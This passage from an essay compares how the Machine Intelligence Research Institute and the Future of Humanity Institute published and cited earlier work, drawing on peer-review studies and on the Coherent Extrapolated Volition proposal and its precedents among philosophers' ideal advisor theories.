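# Blog-first publishing and citation practice in early alignment research: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute

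## The two institutes, where they published and how much

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems, especially those more capable than people, to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Two small research groups wrote about it long before it became a mainstream topic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a California charity founded in 2000 and called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until 2013. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was an Oxford University institute that operated from 2005 to 2024. MIRI's researchers wrote first, and often only, for the web, while FHI's worked inside a philosophy faculty and published heavily in journals and academic books.

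Questions about what a machine should value, or how it should choose under uncertainty, belong to subjects that moral philosophers and decision theorists have long studied. Critics complain that alignment writers took up these questions without citing that earlier work. If they are right, informal publishing may have caused the neglect or merely exposed it, or the neglect and the informal publishing may both have resulted from who the writers were and what their employers rewarded.

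*The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in The New Atlantis, an American journal on technology and society, makes the complaint bluntly. "Friendly AI" was the Singularity Institute's name for AI with reliably benevolent goals, and the essay remarks in a parenthesis that most of its theorists show an "apparent ignorance of over two millennia of serious ethical inquiry". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder and main early author, had described a friendly being as one that does what people ask, causes no involuntary pain, death, bodily alteration or violation of personal environment, and tries to stop such things when it sees them. The essay's counterexample is an armed robot watching a gunman squeeze the trigger. The robot must either cause a death by shooting or allow one by holding still. Yudkowsky's description lists bad outcomes but gives no way to rank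 them, which is the part moral philosophers argue about.

This is thin evidence of neglect. The essay points out that Yudkowsky's definition nearly repeats the first two of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, but the passage that makes the charge of neglect names no philosopher whose argument Yudkowsky had reproduced, and "two millennia" is too vague to check. The essay also doesn't separate the two institutes, since it counts endowed projects at Oxford as part of the same movement.

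Some insiders acknowledged an academic precedent for their work. *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy*, a post on the forum where much of this writing appeared, traces the forum's style of philosophy to the naturalism of W. V. O. Quine, who treated philosophy as continuous with science. The post tells readers that they need not dismiss or avoid the discipline, but an update advises most people against spending their time on Quine.

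### A charity and a university group

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, when Yudkowsky was twenty. He had been putting essays about superhuman intelligence on the web since 1996. The online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists his early documents by version number. *Coding a Transhuman AI* reached version 2.2.0 in September 2000, and *Creating Friendly AI*, his first long treatment of how to give a machine safe goals, went from version 0.9 to 1.0 between April and June 2001. He announced drafts on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and the far future that opened in February 2000.

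The institute relied on donations, which it began accepting in April 2001. In 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, and the investor Peter Thiel became an important backer, leading a drive that winter that matched gifts up to $100,000. It spent much of the money on outreach. It ran the Singularity Summit, an annual popular conference, from 2006 to 2012, and began bringing in visiting fellows in 2009. Luke Muehlhauser, executive director from November 2011, turned it towards research while its staff were also arguing over whether journals were worth the trouble. It took its present name in January 2013. Larger donations came later from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which gave $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new research private by default because it feared misuse.

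FHI's history comes mainly from *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024). Anders Sandberg, who had worked there since 2006, called it the institute's epitaph and warned that it was neither unbiased nor complete. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 as a three-year project with money from the technology writer James Martin, whose donation also created a school for interdisciplinary research at Oxford. Up to 2016 that school supplied about 60 per cent of FHI's funds, the insurer Amlin 20 per cent and private donors the rest. In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the staff grew to about forty. The Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

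Most of those forty did not work on technical alignment. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a head count of the field, puts MIRI and FHI at ten full-time technical posts each. FHI also came to the subject late. Its first large project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs and implants that improve the mind or body. Its members had discussed the dangers of AI for years, Sandberg writes, but AI became a core part of their academic work only around 2010. In 2009 Bostrom had begun a book on threats to human survival, and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012, about ten years after *Creating Friendly AI* came out.

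### Kinds of document and who checks them

"Published" has a broad meaning here. *TAI safety bibliographic database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020), a catalogue of writing on the safety of very powerful AI, sorts documents largely by who vets them. Journal articles and conference papers have passed peer review, in which outside specialists assess a manuscript before it is accepted. A white paper has an institution's endorsement but no outside review. A manuscript or preprint is a paper that its authors intend for academic publication, or post on a public server, before any referee has approved it. Everything else on the web goes into one large category of material not intended for review. Dividing that category more finely gives eight kinds of document.

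| Document | Who checks it before it appears | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mailing-list message | The author alone | Messages on SL4, from 2000 |
| Blog post | The author alone; readers comment afterwards | Posts on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong |
| Web essay | The author, and any colleagues who offer comments | *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) |
| Technical report | The institute that issues it | *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (FHI, 2008) |
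| Preprint | The authors; server staff may screen for topic and form | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) |
| Book chapter | The volume's editors, sometimes with outside readers | Yudkowsky's chapters in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) |
| Conference paper | Outside specialists, usually to a fixed deadline | *The Windfall Clause* (FHI, 2020) |
| Journal article | Outside specialists and an editor, who can demand revisions | *The Reversal Test* in *Ethics* (FHI, 2006) |

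Technical reports are hard to classify because they look like papers. The Future of Humanity Institute lists 26 of them from 2008 to 2024 in its *Archived Papers*, each with a series number. It explains there that some papers were too brief, too technical or too far from mainstream interest for a journal. That explanation does not fit all of the reports, since some later appeared in journals. *Racing to the Precipice*, a model of competition between AI developers, was report 2013-1 and appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016. Bostrom's report on openness in AI development, 2016-1, appeared in *Global Policy* a year later.

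Approval by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) also meant little. The title page of Tickell's *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) gives a full academic citation, including the page range, but states that the views in it are the authors' own and not necessarily FHI's. FHI's publication lists did little to help readers distinguish types of publication. One list puts conference papers, journal articles, preprints and technical reports in a single sequence.

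Blog posts were not reviewed before publication, but a popular one could draw a long comment thread within hours, and the objections stayed on the page for everyone to read. Other work got less consistent attention. *An alignment journal features and policies*, a plan for a peer-reviewed journal in the field, states that all but the most popular preprints, institute reports and forum posts often go without deep expert review. Academic institutions also give experts little credit for reviewing such work, so few have a reason to do it.

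### How to tell whether a text deals with earlier work

Counting references is the obvious test of scholarship and a bad one. An author can list sixty works and miss the one that made the same argument thirty years before. Literature engagement, as a measure, asks how a text treats the earlier published work closest to its main idea, which is its nearest precedent. It comes down to four questions:

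1. Does the text name its nearest precedent?
2. Does it use the precedent's vocabulary, or say how its own terms translate into it?
3. Does it answer the objections that other scholars had already raised against the precedent?
4. How long after the first public version did any of this happen?

A text can do well on one of these and badly on another, for example by citing a philosopher but ignoring the standard reply to that philosopher. A writer who coins a new term for an old idea also hides the connection from readers and search engines. In *Moral machines*, a peer-reviewed chapter, Wallach and Vallor object that work on value alignment relies on computationally convenient notions such as utility functions and agent preferences, which in their view have no ethical significance in themselves. On that view, a writer could cite every relevant philosopher and still lose the ethics by translating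 the terms into the language of optimisation.

The obvious date for a work is often the wrong one to use. Bostrom and Sandberg's article "Cognitive Enhancement" appeared in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in 2009, but Bostrom had put a draft on his website in 2006. A comparison that dates web essays from their first posting and journal articles from their printing would date this article three years too late. The four questions show only what an author put in the text, which is all that a reader looking for the earlier work can use. They don't show what the author had read.

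### Output from 2008 to 2010

In 2011 Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong contributor, wanted to know which institute would make better use of his donations. He used FHI's achievement report for 2008 to 2010 and, because the Singularity Institute had produced no equivalent, compiled its record mostly from its blog. His *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* is a rare side-by-side count from the period.

| | FHI | Singularity Institute |
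|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22 highlighted journal articles | 15 on its publications page |
| Books and chapters | 3 books, 34 book chapters | No separate figure |
| Citations, by Google Scholar | 59 to the articles, 15 to the brain emulation report | 1 |
| Blog writing | No figure | About a million words of Sequences |
| Talks | 95 | No count, but far fewer |
| Money | About $711,000 for the year to autumn 2009 | $426,000 in 2008, $628,000 in 2009 |
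| Staff | Two researchers for half the period | Three people on salary in 2008 and 2009 |

The Sequences are Yudkowsky's long series of linked posts on reasoning, ethics and AI. Sotala thought they might matter more than everything else in the table combined, but had no way to measure this. They also do not fit the dates neatly, since Yudkowsky wrote most of them between 2006 and 2009.

FHI's lead in formal output is smaller than the totals suggest, although Sotala judged its record "a lot more impressive overall". Its three books are two titles. One is counted twice, in hardback and paperback, and the other is a paperback of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, which first came out in 2002. Of the 59 citations, 39 went to "Cognitive Enhancement", the article with the three-year head start. The other 21 articles had 20 citations in total, about one each. The Singularity Institute's 15 papers were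 cited even less, and three of them were talks or working papers and one was software. Neither institute yet had much of an academic readership for what it wrote in those years.

Sotala acknowledged that Google Scholar's counts included self-citations and pages that hardly deserved to count, and that papers from 2010 had barely had time to be cited. FHI was also less focused on AI, which matters a good deal for alignment. Its most cited article was about improving human brains, and one commenter complained that a former FHI researcher had been writing about Locke's answer to a puzzle in the philosophy of perception. The funding figure is an estimate. Another reader found about £231,000 of donations in FHI's annual report and doubled it because donations made up roughly half the budget.

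A count like this measures how much each institute published and how often other people cited it, so even perfect numbers could not settle the charge of neglect, which concerns whom the institutes cited. FHI's larger output shows that referees often reviewed its authors' work. That is a reason to expect fuller references in its papers, but confirming it would require checking them.

Any later tally has the same problem. Riedel and Deibel left blog posts out of their statistics for 2016 to 2020 because they had collected them too haphazardly. For 2020, they had only some MIRI blog posts and a few MIRI papers that had circulated as preprints for several years, so MIRI nearly disappears from such figures by the end of the period.

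### Writing for academics

Sandberg reports that between November 2005 and July 2007 FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books, and had 32 more journal papers in preparation. That is about two journal papers a month from a handful of salaried researchers and some unpaid associates. Sotala's figure of 22 is not evidence that FHI later slowed down, because it covers only the articles that FHI chose to highlight.

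FHI's members "felt strongly constrained to produce papers that were academically legible", Sandberg writes, and sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Job candidates also needed a record that outside academics could understand, because outside faculty members sat on the appointment panels. Sandberg quotes a LessWrong comment from someone at FHI, who explained that without unrestricted donations "we have to chase academic funding pots" and do less important work to get them.

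Elsewhere in the same document, Sandberg says that FHI gave little weight to credentials and the ordinary academic game, and tried to shield its researchers from it. The dates help reconcile the two accounts. Money was tightest in the early years, and Open Philanthropy's large unrestricted grants arrived in 2017 and 2018. The pressure to satisfy academic readers was therefore probably strongest while AI was still a sideline at FHI, and had eased by the time alignment was a main line of work. On hiring, however, Sandberg complains that the university's rules made it nearly impossible to employ anyone without a conventional academic background. Most of FHI's authors had trained in places that teach people to look for earlier literature, regardless of what they felt obliged to write.

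The Singularity Institute had no faculty, no outside panel to make appointments and little grant income tied to academic output. One of its staff, commenting on Sotala's post, thought this allowed a useful division of labour with FHI. FHI drew credibility from Oxford and produced peer-reviewed papers and university-press books, while the Singularity Institute was free of the university's conservatism and could do odd things that worked, such as the Sequences.

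### Two shared blogs

Overcoming Bias, the blog for which Yudkowsky wrote many of the Sequences, was partly a university project. It began in November 2006 as a group blog on rationality and the future. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and an unpaid research associate of FHI, started it, and Sandberg counts it as part of FHI's outreach. *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* gives the names of the 21 contributors listed on an early version of the site. Yudkowsky was one of them. Others were Bostrom, Sandberg and their FHI colleagues Rebecca Roache, Nicholas Shackel and Guy Kahane, as well as academic philosophers from elsewhere such as Michael Huemer and Eric Schliesser. If Yudkowsky missed a precedent in his posts there, some of these philosophers might have recognised it, although they had no obligation to read him or to point it out.

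Overcoming Bias later became Hanson's personal blog. LessWrong, the forum that grew out of it, opened in February 2009 and had drawn over a million visitors by the end of 2010. Both institutes claimed credit for LessWrong. Sotala credited the Singularity Institute because Yudkowsky had created so much of the forum, and a commenter said FHI had contributed mainly an endorsement, a link and Hanson's writing on Overcoming Bias. FHI's work also circulated on LessWrong. *Link dump Future of Humanity Institute technical reports*, a post there, collects the reports and includes a request to cite each one in full academic form, with its series number.

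Yudkowsky also spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. His chapters went through the same editors as everyone else's in the book, and Bostrom's posts on Overcoming Bias received no more review than Yudkowsky's did. But FHI researchers had a reason to turn promising blog posts into journal articles, since the institute's grants and appointments depended on such publications, whereas researchers at the Singularity Institute could leave theirs as posts.

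## How a publishing format could change what authors cite

If the Singularity Institute's writers, who had little need for journal articles, missed more of the earlier literature than FHI's writers did, there would be at least three possible explanations.

The format explanation is that informal publishing caused writers to neglect earlier work, and that the same people would have found and cited it if they had written up the same ideas for journals. The visibility explanation is that nearly everyone's first drafts leave out earlier work, but academics add the missing citations before they publish, while bloggers post the drafts. The common-cause explanation is that the writers' training, discipline and incentives led them both to publish on the web and to neglect the literature, so changing the format alone would have made little difference.

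### What each explanation predicts

| Comparison | Format | Visibility | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One author in several formats | Posts neglect earlier work more than the author's drafts for journals do | Posts are no worse than the author's private drafts | The author treats earlier work much the same everywhere |
| Authors from both institutes on one blog | Similar gaps | Similar gaps | Fewer gaps in posts by FHI's philosophers |
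| First and final versions of one idea | Gaps close because referees object, or because the author expects them to | Gaps close through ordinary revision, often before review | Gaps close when a trained co-author joins or the employer's rewards change |

Comparing authors on one blog is the cleanest test of the common-cause explanation, because they all published in the same format. If the Oxford philosophers on Overcoming Bias named their precedents and Yudkowsky did not, neither the format nor the exposure of first drafts could explain the difference. If both neglected their precedents equally, that would count against the common-cause explanation but would not show which of the other two was right. Deciding between those two requires a draft that an author wrote for a journal and had not yet shown to a referee, and few such drafts survive.

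The effects of incentives are also hard to separate from those of format. An author who expects referees will often search the literature before submitting, so the format can improve a paper even when no referee requests changes. But that author may be writing for a journal only because an employer rewards it, in which case the common-cause explanation would also account for the improvement. All three explanations can be partly true.

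### From a quick post to a missing precedent

Suppose a blogger has an idea about machine ethics in the morning and wants to post it by evening. She searches for earlier work using her own name for the idea. If she coined the name, she finds her own posts and those of people who got the name from her, but misses a forty-year-old discussion that used a different one. She has only a few hours, so she doesn't write to a colleague in another department. She cites with hyperlinks, and a post on the same site is easier to cite because it takes seconds to link and every reader can open it, whereas an old journal article may be behind a paywall. Readers who follow her links find more posts in the same vocabulary, and those who go on to write their own start from there. She publishes the post herself, so nobody can require her to add a reference first.

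Only some of this is specific to blogs. Same-day deadlines and the lack of a referee are, but academics also coin terms and leave out references in journal articles. In *A Break in the Citation Patterns*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson (2024) raises the possibility that some citations were left out before the internet because authors did not want to go to the library for page numbers.

Comments have the opposite effect, because readers who know of earlier work can point it out. For example, Daily Nous' *Citation Problems in Philosophy* (2015), an item on a news blog for philosophers, reported a post in which Meena Krishnamurthy and Jessica Wilson accused their profession of failing to cite relevant work. The editor noted, "with a touch of friendly irony", that they had not cited Marcus Arvan's earlier guest post on the same theme. Krishnamurthy replied in the comments that they were updating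 their post to cite it.

That repair needed a reader who knew the earlier work and an author willing to edit. If the author doesn't edit the post, the earlier work is mentioned only in the comments, where later readers may never see it.

### Not citing and not having read

An author may know a work and still not cite it. In the discussion under the same Daily Nous item, the philosopher Adrian Piper described an article by a former student that relied heavily on concepts Piper had defined in the same highly regarded journal, but did not cite Piper. Piper said that a citation would have endangered the student's relations with dissertation advisers who had parted from Piper on bad terms, and that the editors must have known the earlier article. This account gives only one side of a quarrel and omits the names. If it is accurate, the author and editors all knew the earlier article, and peer review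 did not correct the omission.

Authors also cite work they have not read. In *How People Cite Old Papers in Philosophy vs. Psychology*, Knobe (2025) writes that psychologists quite commonly do this with decades-old papers, while philosophers expect one another to read such papers carefully before describing them. A referee can help an author who doesn't know a body of work just by naming it, but an author who knows the work and prefers to leave it out needs a reason to include it, such as the threat of rejection.

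Adding a reference may not change a paper's argument. Suppose Ann and Ben each submit a paper with twenty references, arguing that a household robot should settle family disputes by adding up how strongly each person wants each outcome. A referee tells both about an old objection, that nobody can measure the strength of different people's desires on the same scale. Ann adds a sentence telling readers to "see also" three works on the problem. Ben adds one reference, accepts the objection and has the robot hold a vote instead. Ann's reference list has grown by 15 per cent and Ben's by 5 per cent, but only Ben has changed his argument. Of the four questions about literature engagement, Ann's paper now does better on naming the precedent but not on answering objections.

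### What peer review does to reference lists

Stephen (2021), in *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing*, read the referees' reports on 40 articles from three health, psychology and research-integrity journals and compared the articles with the preprints posted before review. Authors added 335 references, about eight per paper. These made up 17.4 per cent of all the references in either version, and authors removed another 7.2 per cent. The texts barely changed by one measure, which compares the word frequencies of two documents, and 95 per cent of the papers scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for similarity to their preprints. Stephen allows that this measure may be too blunt to detect the changes that review brings about, and it might well miss Ben's switch from adding to voting.

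Referees suggested literature in 69 of their 1,430 comments, or fewer than two such comments per paper. Authors made the suggested change 45 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for all comments that called for a response. They acted more often when a referee complained that important background was missing, doing so in 34 of 43 cases. The format explanation partly depends on referees demanding references, and some do, but authors often refuse.

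A much larger comparison gives a smaller figure. Akbaritabar, Stephen and Squazzoni (2021), in *A study of referencing changes in preprint-publication pairs across multiple fields*, matched 6,024 preprints with their published versions. However, their database lacked more than half of the preprints' references, and about 85 per cent of the references it classed as new were already in the preprints. The usable figures come from 98 pairs they checked by hand. In those, authors had added 7.9 per cent of the references and removed 3.6 per cent. Half of the additions accompanied a new interpretation of the results or a new account of the background. Another 8.6 per cent of the additions came with no change to the surrounding text.

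Earlier drafts change far more. In an article for *The American Sociologist*, the sociologist Teplitskiy compared 30 papers from annual meetings of the American Sociological Association with the versions later published in two leading journals. In the 23 pairs he examined most closely, only 31 per cent of the references in the draft's theory and literature sections remained in those sections of the published article, compared with 59 per cent of the variables in the statistical analysis. The average number of theory references rose from 34 to 41, an increase small enough to be due to chance, so the authors had mostly replaced references rather than added them.

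One of these papers, by Christopher Bail on attitudes to immigrants in Europe, resembles Ann's on a larger scale. Between 2006 and 2008 its theory references rose from 29 to 64, while the data and analysis stayed the same.

Teplitskiy's 31 per cent is far below the other results. About 91 per cent of the preprint's references survived in Stephen's sample, and about 96 per cent did in the hand-checked pairs. The fields differ, and Teplitskiy counted only the theory sections, but the age of the draft probably matters most. Authors in Stephen's sample posted their preprints about three weeks before submission on average, when they had finished most of their reading. Teplitskiy's examples took two to five years to get from the meeting to the journal, which left time for comments from colleagues, workshops and perhaps several sets of referees. He assumes that peer review was central to the changes,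 but his method can't separate its effect from the other influences.

A blog post written in an afternoon is more like the conference draft than the polished preprint, which supports the visibility explanation. One of the sociology drafts had no references in its theory and literature sections, and its authors had asked people not to cite or circulate it without permission. The published version had a normal number of references. Teplitskiy thinks the authors may already have had the framing in mind when they left it out of the draft. If they had put that draft on a blog, a critic could have accused them of ignoring existing work in sociology.

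Strang and Siler's study of 38 articles in organisational research, which Akbaritabar and colleagues summarise, falls between these results. Reference lists grew by an average of 26 per cent between submission and publication, and articles that received harsher criticism tended to have larger changes to their references.

None of this evidence comes from philosophy. Five of the 6,024 pairs came from the humanities, and none of those five were in the hand-checked results. *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* (2018) used samples from physics, mathematics and biology, and cautions that results could differ in other disciplines because their review and editorial practices vary considerably.

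Referees also steer authors towards the referees' own work. Akbaritabar and colleagues cite a study by Thombs and others in which nearly a third of the references that referees recommended were to their own work. Stephen found a lower share, 13 of 69 suggestions, but 37 per cent of the referees were anonymous, so the true number was probably higher. Authors accepted 54 per cent of the suggestions to cite a referee's own work and 43 per cent of the others. *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (2022) describes a journal editor who asked authors more than 50 times to cite the editor's work, three times as often as the editor requested anyone else's. It warns that such cases are extreme, and that authors who don't know who reviewed their paper can mistake an honest suggestion for self-promotion. The choice of referee could matter a great deal for a paper on machine ethics, because a computer scientist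 and a moral philosopher would probably notice different omissions.

All of these before-and-after comparisons cover only papers that journals accepted, so they leave out rejection, the strongest sanction a referee can recommend. If a journal rejects a paper because a referee recognises an old idea in it, there is no published version to compare with the draft. The studies may therefore understate the effect of review on missing precedents.

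### How much philosophers cite

Philosophers cite sparingly, so a short reference list is weak evidence of neglect. Petrovich (2018), in *Forms, Patterns, Structures*, reports 58,281 references in 4,966 articles from five leading philosophy journals between 1985 and 2014, or about 12 per article. The sociologist Kieran Healy (2013), in *Lewis and the Women*, reports roughly 34,000 citations in 2,200 articles from four such journals between 1993 and 2013, or about 15 per article. An abstract by Martin Davies and Angelito Calma, listed in PhilArchive's *Results for 'citation analysis'*, reports 21,772 references in 2,353 articles from the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, or about nine per article, over a much longer period. The median in Stephen's sample was 44.

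Database counts may be too low, since the lists that Akbaritabar and colleagues checked tended to lack books and older publications. Daily Nous' *Should Philosophy Articles Be Shorter?* (2015) reports much higher numbers from a reader who counted by hand in sample issues of *Ethics*. The average was 17 notes or references per article in 1975, 47 in 1995 and 57 in 2015. The sample was only one issue per decade, and a note is not always a reference, but an increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

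Philosophers also receive few citations. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel found that their field ranks 126th of 131 on one measure, as Leiter Reports' *Philosophy is a low-citation field* (2022) reported. That ranking concerns citations received, whereas the criticism of alignment writers concerns citations given. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Philosophy Citation Practices Revisited* (2015), Jamie Dreier pointed out that the two averages should match if few citations cross the field's borders, because every citation one article receives is given by another. Books complicate this comparison. Schwitzgebel explains in Daily Nous' *Citation Rates by Academic Field* (2022) that citation indexes often miss citations in and of books, which are central to the humanities, but he also says that philosophers cite each other less than scientists do.

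Longer reference lists do not always mean closer engagement. Petrovich also read 60 articles from the 1950s to the 2000s and classified their 1,293 citations by purpose. Citations that merely survey the state of a debate took up a growing share from the 1960s onwards, while those that support the author's own claims rose and fell with no steady trend. Daily Nous' *Philosophy* reports Michael Prinzing's count of 38,442 articles in 21 journals, in which the share citing any empirical source rose from under 10 per cent in the early 1970s to over 50 per cent by the 2020s. One commenter wondered whether longer lists alone could explain the rise. Another, Tomasz Żuradzki, observed that work on human enhancement, FHI's first big subject, often cites science that has little effect on the argument.

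Philosophers draw their citations from a restricted circle. Schwitzgebel, Huang and colleagues (2018) found in *The Insularity of Anglophone Philosophy* that 97 per cent of citations in a sample of articles from elite English-language journals went to works originally written in English. They also found that 96 per cent of those journals' editorial board members worked in countries where most people speak English. An internet forum that links mainly to itself is more insular, since the philosophers could draw on all of English-language philosophy, but the habit of citing one's own community predates blogs.

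Krishnamurthy and Wilson's complaint about their profession sounds much like the critics' complaint about alignment research. They list three failures: crediting an argument to the wrong person, ignoring a large existing literature, and presenting an account as new when others already take it for granted. Wilson's example is the recent enthusiasm for "grounding", the relation between a fact and the more basic facts it depends on. Its promoters claimed that philosophers since Quine had neglected such dependence, but Wilson says this claim bears no resemblance to what philosophers had been doing.

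These complaints are about philosophers with doctorates writing for refereed journals, so peer review evidently doesn't prevent the neglect of earlier work. Krishnamurthy and Wilson propose that referees reject papers for omitting clearly relevant work, which would hardly be necessary if referees already did so. But Krishnamurthy and Wilson give cases without a rate, so journals could still miss far fewer precedents than blogs do.

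Some of their readers found the standard too demanding. The philosopher David Wallace argued that a research article must credit the ideas it uses and check that its own ideas are new, but need not survey everything on the topic. Richard Yetter Chappell worried that more time on scholarship would leave less for developing new ideas. Wallace's standard is fairer for a blog post because it allows a short reference list while still requiring the author not to present an old argument as new.

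### Limits of comparing versions

Only some posts become papers. Even for computer science preprints, which authors often intend to publish, the final version can be hard to find. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) explains that some preprints never pass peer review, some appear in venues that the usual indexes don't cover, and others come out with a new title, new content or different authors.

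For blog posts, this selection can mislead in both directions. Authors probably develop the posts they care most about, so the surviving pairs may exaggerate how often gaps close. But if a commenter shows that an idea is forty years old, the author might sensibly drop it, and the surviving pairs would then omit a case where the informal process worked.

When a self-taught writer publishes with a trained philosopher and the references improve, the philosopher may have added the better ones before any referee saw the draft. That would fit the common-cause explanation, but a reader of the finished paper could easily credit the journal with the improvement.

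An author revising an essay in 2015 also had far better tools for finding old articles than one who put the same idea on the web in 2001, so better search may explain some apparent effects of review. The size of this effect is uncertain. Weatherson thinks the internet changed philosophy more by letting written ideas spread before publication than by making references easier to look up, and his citation counts, which cover 100 journals, show no sharp break around 2000. Comparing texts from the same year avoids the difference in search tools, and the posts on Overcoming Bias allow such a comparison between the two institutes.

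## Coherent extrapolated volition: from a web essay to the literature on ideal advisors

In May 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should aim to do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Moral philosophers had worked on similar ideas for decades, but he did not mention their work. Between 2011 and 2014 other writers connected his proposal to that work, and their texts show which precedents he had left out and how much those precedents mattered.

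### The proposal

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A and his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

Fred needs only one fact to correct his choice of box. But to say how to program an AI that would shape humanity's future, he would first need years of education, which might make him a different person. Yudkowsky's AI would therefore model human minds and predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would act where these predictions agreed strongly enough. Yudkowsky called the result humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

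A prediction of a person's wishes has "spread" if it could come out several ways, and "muddle" if those wishes conflict, as with someone who would turn down a banana but complain about not having one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as he is now. Agreement depends on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent.

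The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our remote future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should then stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but should not fill anyone's life with them. If the predictions are too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem for a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

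Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting point, and humanity's answer might be to replace it with a different program. He distrusted anyone who wanted to give an AI a short list of moral principles, because the list would permanently preserve the programmers' mistakes. He pointed out that much about America in 2000 would have horrified Americans of 1800.

### What the essay cites

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser remarked in a forum discussion that the essay contained no citations, although philosophers had discussed the same ideas for centuries. He was right about scholarly citations. The essay has no reference list and names no philosopher, and its links go to the SL4 mailing list's wiki and the institute's own pages. Yudkowsky does credit Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* for his interest in the idea, and he mentions several other works of science fiction and names some of the people whose questions he answers.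 The institute later reissued the essay under its new name, with page numbers and a suggested citation, but still without references.

He also claims that he had not seen "a single other proposal for AI morality" that allowed for the programmers being wrong. He doesn't name the proposals he had seen, so a reader can't check this, but the claim is limited to AI and could well be true. Muehlhauser estimates that only about two dozen works on giving an AI ethical goals existed in 2004.

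Yudkowsky admits that he often invents terms. He writes of his first attempts to design a goal system that programmers could correct: "I knew the math, but I didn't know the standard names." He had read some of the relevant technical literature. In a mailing-list message from June 2004, he explained expected utility, the standard measure of how good a risky option is, by starting from the consistency conditions on decisions from which theorists had first derived it. He knew decision theory, but his essay shows no comparable knowledge of ethics.

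Yudkowsky also wrote quickly. He opens the essay by predicting that it will be obsolete by late June, then notes that it became obsolete in two days. Halfway through, he changes his mind about an important part of the proposal and leaves both versions in.

Readers might have supplied the missing precedents, but Yudkowsky restricted one kind of discussion. Anyone who wanted to argue on SL4 about what CEV would decide had to have donated to the institute, at rates from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for a permanent pass. He thought such arguments were fun and useless. Readers could point out problems without donating, but several of the standard objections to the philosophers' theories are claims about what an idealised person would conclude, so a reader who raised one might have had trouble showing that it was exempt.

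### Ideal observers and ideal advisors

In 1952, Roderick Firth published the best-known ideal observer theory. On his account, to call an act right is roughly to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent.

Other philosophers used a similar device to explain what is good for one particular person, and had the same reason as Yudkowsky for looking past what people actually ask for. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) gives the example of a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Richard Brandt had argued in 1979 that a person's rational desires are those that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

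Full information also creates a problem, which Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (forum name crazy88) illustrate with someone who wants to go to the cinema. That person would do well to look up the showing times, but a fully informed version of them already knows the times and so has no desire to look. Peter Railton's 1986 solution was to treat the informed version as an advisor. On this view, what is good for Fred is what an informed and rational Fred would want the actual Fred to want. Philosophers call this an ideal advisor theory.

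David Lewis's 1989 version comes closest to another part of CEV, its treatment of desires about desires. For Lewis, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible, and to value something is to want to want it. Yudkowsky also writes that we may want things we don't want to want. In one example, Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred but also wants to become someone who hates nobody, and Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

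Railton is therefore the nearest precedent for how CEV treats an individual, and Lewis for its use of the person one wishes to be. Both published at least fifteen years before the 2004 essay, and critics of their approach had also published by then. In 1995, Connie Rosati doubted that the idea of a fully informed person was coherent, because people understand a life from a particular point of view. She also questioned why such a person's advice should have authority over the actual person. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) concluded that the whole approach was unworkable.

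### Sobel's argument from experience

Suppose a woman is choosing between a strict convent and life on tour with a band. Sobel holds that we can judge some lives only by living them. If these are two such lives, her ideal advisor must have lived both. But an advisor who remembers years on tour will not experience the convent as a nun without those memories would.

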